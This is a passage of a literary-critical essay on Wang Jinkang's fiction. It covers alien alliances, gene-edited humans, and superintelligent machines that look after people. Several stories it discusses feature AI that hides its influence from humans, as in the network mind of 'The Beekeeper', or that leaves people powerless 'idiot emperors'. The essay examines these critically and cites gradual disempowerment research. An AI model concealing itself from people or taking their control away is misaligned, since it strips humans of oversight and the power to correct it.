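Liu Weiping thinks Wang himself holds the story's moral, that humans should keep some of their "wolf nature", even if this leads to wars, or they will be lambs when aliens invade. But Jiang Yuanshan's alertness is what helps humanity in the story, and a person, such as a detective, can be alert to evil without sharing it. A planet could also keep an army and good intelligence without wanting to colonise its benefactor.

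The wolf nature has another drawback, which Liu Weiping doesn't mention. To God's people, a human leader who repays his rescuer by kidnapping him looks much like the civilisation that destroyed them, which gives them a strong reason to attack first. Both sides are then in the position of Schelling's armed householder and burglar, each of whom may shoot first for fear that the other will.

### Who draws the line

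Jiang Xiaoyuan mentions that a similar level of civilisation and shared pressure from outside help different peoples to form a circle. These conditions make the theory testable, because one can check them before seeing who cooperates. The novel's God meets neither condition, since he is far above humans and the pressure on them comes from his own people. He finds humans wicked and tiresome, yet he sides with them after watching over them for 100,000 years, apparently because he has come to love them as a parent does. Long acquaintance and affection seem to matter at least as much as equality.

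The novel's third answer is that, for anyone who herds the people, the crucial thing is to decide where to draw the edge of the circle. This herdsman uncomfortably resembles Yan Zhe. If a ruler can decide where the line runs, the line is partly policy, and nobody can excuse what happens outside it as a law of nature. Zia Baz, the terrorist in *Cross*, draws his own line. Ma and Wang Yanxun point out that he leaves the Americans and the Japanese outside his moral community, which allows him to spray them with smallpox.

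Ma and Wang Yanxun define a moral community as everything that one ought to treat morally. They argue that it should include all living things, even viruses, partly because viruses need living hosts and humans need viruses to keep their immune systems fit. This confuses whether something is useful to others with whether it deserves moral treatment. A newborn baby gives nothing back but has a full claim to care, while a useful virus may have no claim at all. The symbiosis circle describes who cooperates with whom, so it cannot settle who deserves decent treatment, which is what Yan Xiaochen's rebuke to her husband is about.

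The circle of altruism can widen. Jiang Xiaoyuan finds in the novel a seedling of altruism that has grown through all the slaughter and may yet outgrow it. But if a circle depends on an outside enemy, it can never include everybody, because nobody would be left outside. Argentine ants in California illustrate the problem. They belong to supercolonies whose workers mix freely between nests hundreds of kilometres apart, but where two supercolonies meet, their workers fight to the death.

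However, people may not need an enemy to cooperate. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two teams and had them compete for prizes. The boys were soon raiding each other's cabins. Bringing the teams together didn't reduce the hostility, but it faded after the researchers arranged problems that neither team could solve alone, such as a failure of the water supply. This is encouraging evidence about cooperation between humans, but because the boys were alike in age and background, it is rather weak evidence about cooperation with aliens.

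A successor made by humans would probably begin inside the circle but might not stay there. While it was weak it would need its makers, and for a time the two might be roughly equal, which is when the novel's conditions favour an alliance. Once it had surpassed them, the successor would decide who was inside the circle. The fact that humans had created it would not keep them safe, as the inhabitants of God's home world found out. Being brought up together might count for more, but Kong Zheyun grew up with Yuanyuan as her little brother and still goes after him with a gun. The best hope in *With Me* is God himself, a stronger being who keeps a weaker one inside his circle when he has little to gain from it.

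### Creators undone

Wang told an earlier story about creators and creatures in "Seeds of Mercury" (水星播种, 2002), which he summarised for *Locus* in 2024. A scientist named Sha Wu leaves behind tiny metallic creatures that live in molten metal. Her heir, Chen Yizhe, wants to release them on Mercury, where they might evolve into a civilisation. He argues in a televised debate that humanity is too lonely and could do with a brother. A disabled billionaire, Mr Hong, pays for the mission and joins it as guardian. He lies frozen in Mercury's polar ice and wakes every ten million years to guide the creatures.

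They do become civilised, and they worship Mr Hong as a god. When an expedition finds his body, the believers decide to revive him. A scientist among them, Tu Lala, has discovered the instructions for doing this safely, but he is an outcast because he once collapsed from lack of light and came back to life. The crowd beats him unconscious. The believers take Mr Hong out of the freezer, and the heat destroys him at once. To cover up the mistake, Tu Lala's former student declares that Mr Hong was a false god, and the mob tears apart what is left of him. Later an Atonement sect teaches that they all carry the original sin of having killed their father.

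The symbiosis circle explains little of this. The creatures do not compete with Mr Hong for anything, and they destroy him while trying to bring him back. The creatures' own circle matters more, because it excludes the only person who knows what to do.

*Father Sky, Mother Earth* (天父地母), a later novel that Liu Weiping describes, offers yet another cause. A barely literate billionaire takes fertilised human eggs to a distant planet to save the species. When civilisation begins there, he gives it science and military knowledge from the ship's computer, deletes religion, and plays down logic, psychology and aesthetics as useless to hungry people. Within a few thousand years his pupils invade Earth and exterminate its inhabitants. Liu Weiping blames the lack of humanities in their education. The humanities may not have prevented this, since well-read empires have also exterminated people, but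 the novel does make the pupils' conduct depend on what he taught them.

So Wang's creators fail through exhaustion, botched devotion and bad teaching, and only exhaustion fits the warning against generosity in *With Me*. As usual, Wang is gentler when he speaks for himself than in his novels. He pointed out to *Locus* that even the thousand-year dark age in "Seeds of Mercury", when religion crushes science, comes to an end. He supported the old saying about human goodness with a scene in which Chen Yizhe, just learning to talk, watches a cow being slaughtered and sobs "knife, kill, pitiful", which really happened to Wang's grandson. One toddler's reaction is weak evidence, but his sympathy extended to a cow, which is outside most people's circle of concern.

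## Replacement without conquest: gene editing and machines that look after humans

In several other works by Wang Jinkang, humans lose their place without being attacked. Scientists edit genes until it is hard to say whether the result is human, or machines look after people so well that people have nothing left to decide. Each step can seem kind or useful at the time, so nobody sees a need to fight it.

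Gene editing is the main subject of the New Human tetralogy (新人类四部曲), published in 2002 and 2003. Its novels about engineered people are *Humanoid* (类人), *Leopard Man* (豹人), *Cancer Man* (癌人) and *Dolphin Man* (海豚人).

### The sprinter

In *科技干预与人类困境*, Deng Gen and Xie Yirong (2021) quote a rule from the tetralogy about how far people can safely go. The rule is that humanity becomes alien to itself slowly, but passes the critical point when its efforts go beyond making up for what is lacking (补足) and turn into improvement (改良). Deng and Xie quote it while discussing *Cancer Man*, but they cite a page of *Leopard Man* just before a lawyer's speech in court, so it probably comes from the trial in that book.

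Wang first told the story in "Leopard" (豹, 1998), which Zhao summarises. Xie Baofei, the son of a Chinese American scientist, wins the Olympic 100 metres and breaks the world record by a huge margin. In the novel his time is 9.39 seconds, and the head of the athletics federation swears never to trust experts again, since they had put the human limit at 9.5 or 9.6. (Usain Bolt ran 9.58 in 2009.) An anonymous informant, who is Xie's father, helps a journalist and a veteran sprinter, Tian Yanbao, discover that Xie carries cheetah genes. Under a full moon Xie loses control and bites his fiancée, Tian Ge, to death. Tian Yanbao, who is her cousin, strangles him and stands trial for murder.

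Tian's lawyer argues that a leopard man is not a human being, so human law does not cover him, and Tian goes free. This argument is too broad, because if the law did not cover Xie, the leopard man, Tian could legally have strangled him even before the race. Tian also had a more modest defence, that he lost control after a terrible crime, which would not have required the court to decide whether Xie was human.

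Xie's father argues in court that no sharp line divides humans from animals, that mixing their genes is progress, and that people resist it as they once resisted Darwin. He is right that the line is blurred. People with ancestors from outside Africa carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA, and they are clearly human. But that doesn't make all mixing of human and animal genes safe, and he experimented on a child who could not refuse. Liu Weiping considers the father the real culprit, which seems fairer than the verdict.

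The novel makes two biological arguments against such experiments. One is that the human body is the best balance available in human conditions, so anyone who keeps improving a person's running will end up with a cheetah. The other is that nobody can separate human or animal nature from the genes beneath it, any more than sharpness from a blade. Fan Zhen, a Chinese official, used the same comparison around 500 AD to argue that the soul cannot outlive the body. It works well for his argument but less well for genes, because a knife can have a new handle without becoming any sharper, and a gene for faster muscles likewise need not bring a taste for blood. Wild cheetahs are also timid and hardly ever attack people, so Xie's behaviour under the full moon seems closer to a werewolf's than a cheetah's.

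The killing doesn't support the rule about improvement either, because repairs can also go badly wrong. In two early gene therapy trials, in Paris and London, doctors treated 20 boys born without a working immune system, a defect by any definition. Five of the boys later developed leukaemia because of the treatment, and one of them died.

A better argument for the rule is that a repair has a natural end. Once a boy's immune system works, his doctors can stop. Enhancing a sprinter has no such stopping point, and his rivals have to follow him or lose. This kind of competition could replace natural humans without anyone wishing them harm.

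### Repairs that add up

The boundary between repair and improvement is hard to find. In 1990, David Allen and Norman Fost described two short boys, each likely to grow to about 160 centimetres. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, and the other has very short parents. Giving the hormone to the first boy repairs a defect, while giving it to the second is an improvement, though they would be equally short without it.

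The boundary also moves as people's abilities improve. A society that only makes repairs might count below-average intelligence as a defect. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lifting everyone below 100 up to 100 raises the average to about 106. Around two-thirds of people are then below average, and so count as needing repair. Real health services use a much narrower definition of a defect. Still, in a world where nearly everyone has a brain implant, as in "Adam's Return", an ordinary brain would look like a disability.

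*Cancer Man* has a nastier version of the problem. A company called PPG clones a girl, Hela, from a dead woman's cancer cells. Her Chinese name, 海拉, is also the Chinese name for HeLa cells, which doctors took from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951 without asking her. Hela heals so well that an injured arm never stops growing, and a hospital has to keep cutting it back. Dealers want to breed more people like her for their organs.

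To win over the public, PPG backs a science fiction novel in which people live like the gods of Olympus. They routinely replace their hearts and livers, and only the brain limits how long they live. Replacing one failing heart is a repair, but enough repairs can add a century to a person's life. The rule sets no point in that series of operations at which repair becomes improvement. It also covers only the effects on the patient, while most of the harm here falls on the donors.

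PPG's chairman refuses to treat Hela as human, although his own daughter carried her in the womb. One argument against her in the novel is that no rational person would call the descendant of a single-celled organism one of his own kind. Every human descends from single-celled organisms, so this argument would exclude everyone. Hela wants children as other people do. Pregnancy kills her when the cancer spreads, which ends the hope of cheap organs.

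In *Humanoid*, the engineered people look and think like anyone else but have no fingerprints. They may not marry or have children, and after a set number of years their owners may destroy them. According to Deng and Xie, some humans grow fond of them but hesitate when they realise that their own descendants would have to compete with them. This fear is an unpleasant reason to deny somebody rights, but it is not foolish. If the engineered people are as able as humans and factories can make them faster than parents can raise children, equal rights could leave humans a minority within a few generations.

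### Heirs in the sea

In *Dolphin Man*, a nearby star explodes, and radiation kills everyone on the surface within days. The survivors, who were deep underground or underwater, cannot keep the species going unaided. Two of them, a submarine captain named Ramsfield and a woman named Qin Liangdi, breed "sea people", humans with a frog's webbed feet. Qin then gives dolphins human intelligence. She freezes Ramsfield, who wakes a century later to find the dolphin people in charge and plots to put the sea people in their place.

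Deng and Xie ask whether another species that inherits human intelligence can count as the continuation of human civilisation. The answer depends on what someone wants to continue. Only the sea people continue the family line, but the dolphins have a good claim to continue human knowledge and the ability to add to it. The dolphins have also taken over the place that humans held, and humans of a sort are still alive and can resent this. The dolphins therefore both continue humanity and replace it, though the star had already driven humans out before they took over.

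The claim to continuity is weakest where Deng and Xie admire the dolphin people most. The dolphin people turn down unlimited knowledge and power in favour of a simple, peaceful life, whereas the sea people keep human appearance and human greed. Ramsfield comes round to the dolphin people's view after he loses his family and talks to Wogeluo, a being who knows how many civilisations have risen and vanished. He concludes that history has only enlarged a fight between two ape kings into a fight between two cosmic civilisations. If ambition was central to human civilisation, the dolphin people have improved on that civilisation by giving up a central part of it, rather than by continuing it.

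Their restraint also does harm. The dolphin people have mastered the killer whales but normally let them hunt dolphins, suspending the hunt only in certain places and at certain times under a "sacred ban". As in *Cross*, this morality places the balance of nature above the individual. If a human town could stop tigers from eating its children but did so only on special occasions, the parents would not think it wise.

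### Do not wake the bees

"The Beekeeper" (养蜂人, 1999) begins with the death of Lin Da, a brilliant young researcher who has taken an overdose of sleeping pills at his computer. His screen displays an order not to wake the bees, identified there as the beekeeper's edict. In Yamamoto's Japanese translation, *養蜂家* (2015), the computer's record shows that somebody typed the order at 3.15 a.m., at most 75 minutes before he died. The police suspect murder for months but find only his fingerprints and his girlfriend's on the keyboard.

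Lin had visited a beekeeper several times. Zhao suggests that Lin may himself have been a bee that woke up. He saw a superintelligent god, the computer network, sitting above humanity, and his life's work then seemed as small as a bee's.

Wang returned to the idea in *Humanoid*, where the character Sima Linda tells a beekeeper that he is a god to his bees. He moves them to follow the blossom, takes much of their honey and splits their colonies, and they cannot tell that anyone is doing this. In the novel, a single computer has no more consciousness than a single neuron, but a mind appears once there are enough computers. This mind wants only to think and explore, and it provides humans with the simple services they need. When it interferes in their lives, they attribute this to miracles, fate or coincidence.

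Having many parts probably isn't enough to make a mind. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. How the parts are connected seems to matter more. Honeybee swarms support this view. In *Honeybee Democracy* (2010), Thomas Seeley showed that scouts choose a swarm's new home by dancing for the sites they have found until enough of them gather at one. The swarm usually chooses well, though few of its bees have compared the sites.

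Lin Da's discovery has a different weakness. A keeper whom nobody can detect would explain any coincidence, so no coincidence is good evidence that the keeper exists. In *Humanoid*, Wang solves this problem with a messenger. Sima Linda, who has joined the network mind, enters a disconnected computer through the power line and introduces himself. Deng and Xie explain that he does this only because he has not merged completely, and that a full member would have left humans unaware of the network mind.

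Whether silence is kind depends on whether people could act on the truth. Lin Da's death suggests that some would only despair. But the edict comes from the beekeeper, who benefits from keeping the bees quiet. Deng and Xie also point out that humans built the network, whereas bees did not create their keeper. Humans who learned the truth early enough might still be able to disconnect parts of the network or bargain with it.

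### Idiot emperors

In "The Story of a Lifetime" (一生的故事), everybody knows about the machines and likes them, unlike the hidden network in "The Beekeeper". Three hundred years from now, computers far surpass human intelligence, but they serve as loyal, obedient and endlessly attentive nannies rather than making themselves kings. In Liu Weiping's summary, they eventually put humans on an altar as puppets and "idiot emperors". The phrase recalls Emperor Hui of Jin, who, on hearing that his subjects had no rice, is supposed to have asked why they did not eat minced meat.

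Obedience does not help such an emperor much, because he still has to know what to order. People could tell these computers to stop cooking so that humans could learn to do it. But no single person has much reason to do so, since he would eat a worse dinner and the world would stay the same. Later, nobody would know enough to give the order sensibly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues add that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. Once machines supply both, people could lose influence even if no machine ever sought power.

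"Sunday Virus" (星期日病毒) has a similar future. Machines do all the chores, people become idle, evolution stops, and humans live on as well-kept pets. Evolution would not actually stop, because selection continues as long as some people leave more descendants than others for inherited reasons. In a world of perfect comfort, it would probably favour those who most want children. People can also lose a skill much faster than evolution could remove it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. Other changes in those months may have contributed, and the doctors could presumably retrain, which would be harder for a population with no teachers left. Liu Weiping compares the story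 with one by Liu Cixin in which a godlike civilisation lives off its machines until nobody can repair a light bulb.

The pets may still be happy, which makes their loss harder to describe. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked. On this view, Wang's humans have lost their freedom even if they enjoy their lives. Someone who cares only about happiness would have less to object to, but should still worry that the nannies might break down or change their minds.

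### Big Mama and the ghost

Wang's 2024 novel *Xingge Sandie* very likely grew out of "The Story of a Lifetime". *Wang Jinkang reflects on 30 years shaping Chinese sci-fi* (Zhang Rui, 2026) reports that Wang said in September 2026 that the novel came from a novella he had written more than 20 years before. The report does not name the novella, but both works have a gap of 300 years and machines whose care leaves humanity helpless.

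The machine in the novel is a superintelligent AI called "Big Mama" (大妈妈), who has built a perfect world in which people gradually lose any reason to make an effort. Ge Liang travels back 300 years from this future. His time machine fails and turns him into a "quantum ghost" who can watch and feel but whom nobody can perceive. Big Mama offers to bring him home and rebuild him, but he would lose his memories of loving his wife, so he refuses and stays to watch over her and their son. When a car is about to kill the boy, Ge Liang reassembles his body by force of will and saves him.

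In May 2026, Peng Chao interpreted Ge Liang's refusal as a defence of human dignity against technology, and the rescue as showing that civilisation needs love and free will to survive. Peng saw Big Mama as a warning about people already handing decisions to algorithms in return for convenience.

The refusal supports this reading fairly well. Ge Liang gives up safety to keep a memory, which a pampered emperor would be unlikely to do. However, Big Mama apparently accepts his refusal, and a caretaker who does that is much less alarming than one who overrides it. The rescue is weaker evidence, because Ge Liang is struggling against a fault in a time machine rather than against Big Mama. The rescue also fits badly with Wang's own idea of core science fiction, since quantum physics does not allow a father to become solid by wanting to.

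The novel's emigrants offer a more practical answer. The machine that sends them to other planets can carry only living things, so they will have to manage without a nanny, at least until they can build one, and they tattoo human knowledge on their bodies. They cannot take much, because an adult's whole skin would hold only about 70,000 characters five millimetres wide. Wang's own collected fiction, at 7.5 million characters, would need more than a hundred people. But the emigrants would have to read and use what they carry, which the people at home no longer do.

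So the answer differs from the one in "The Story of a Lifetime", at least for a few people. One man chooses love over comfort and some others leave, but neither act removes Big Mama from power. Liu Cixin reads her differently from Peng, praising her as an original figure in a novel full of fellow feeling and cheerful acceptance of fate.

### What Wang and Liu Cixin say about AI

Wang's recent remarks about AI are calmer than his plots. At a symposium on his work in Beijing on 27 September 2026, he said he had not expected to live to see AI advance so fast and become so much a part of people's lives. There he and Liu Cixin unveiled a plaque for a project that will use AI to turn the work of writers such as Wang into audio and video. When a reporter asked him in November 2026 about short dramas made with AI, he said he would rather see big science fiction productions made that way, according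 to the Guangdong television programme *DV现场* (2026). He thought AI might overtake human screenwriters within five to ten years, and that several million people in film and television would be affected.

Wang expects machines to outperform people in a trade close to his own, and he looks forward to watching the results. He does not sound like Kong Zheyun, who took up a gun against the robot Yuanyuan. His forecast is about jobs, and he did not say that AI would replace humanity.

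Liu Cixin went much further in October 2026, saying in People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026) that he had a strong affection for AI. He argued that humans evolved to survive in the wilderness and, with their present abilities, will never spread beyond Earth, but that AI could. "That future may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful," he said. He also thought that humans still had many options and would probably merge with AI, which is roughly what happens to the hero of "Adam's Return".

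Liu Cixin seems to think it good for intelligence to spread through the universe, regardless of who has it. This is a reasonable view, but it requires at least that the machines that reach the stars feel or care about something. Otherwise, it is hard to see for whom their future would be meaningful. Liu seems to have reservations himself. In Chen's report of the interview, *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (2026), he says that unmanned probes are not enough because human arrival has a significance of its own. He also warns that if AI races ahead while humans stay as they are, AI becomes the alien and survival becomes the first question.

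Wang has not said anything comparable about a future without people. At the symposium he described the tone of all his work, "from 'Adam's Return' to now", as sentimental but not dispirited. "Humanity must strive, but you cannot transcend objective laws," he said, adding that science had to some extent revived fatalism. Both parts of his remark can be true. Ancient critics of the Stoics argued that if a sick man is fated to recover, he needn't call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover by calling one. Likewise, the laws of nature determine what follows from people's efforts, but that is no reason to stop trying.

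By Wang's own account, he is no less resigned than he was in 1993, but his plots suggest a small change. Wang Yadang's resistance achieves nothing and Kong Zheyun can hope only for a delay, whereas Ge Liang saves his son and the emigrants get away. The difference is partly that the later successor, Big Mama, keeps people alive and they can still refuse her. The early stories were not hopeless either, as the implant in "Adam's Return" already came with a hundred days off. Wang's outlook in *Xingge Sandie* is less resigned about what one person can do, but not noticeably less so about who will run the world in 300 years.
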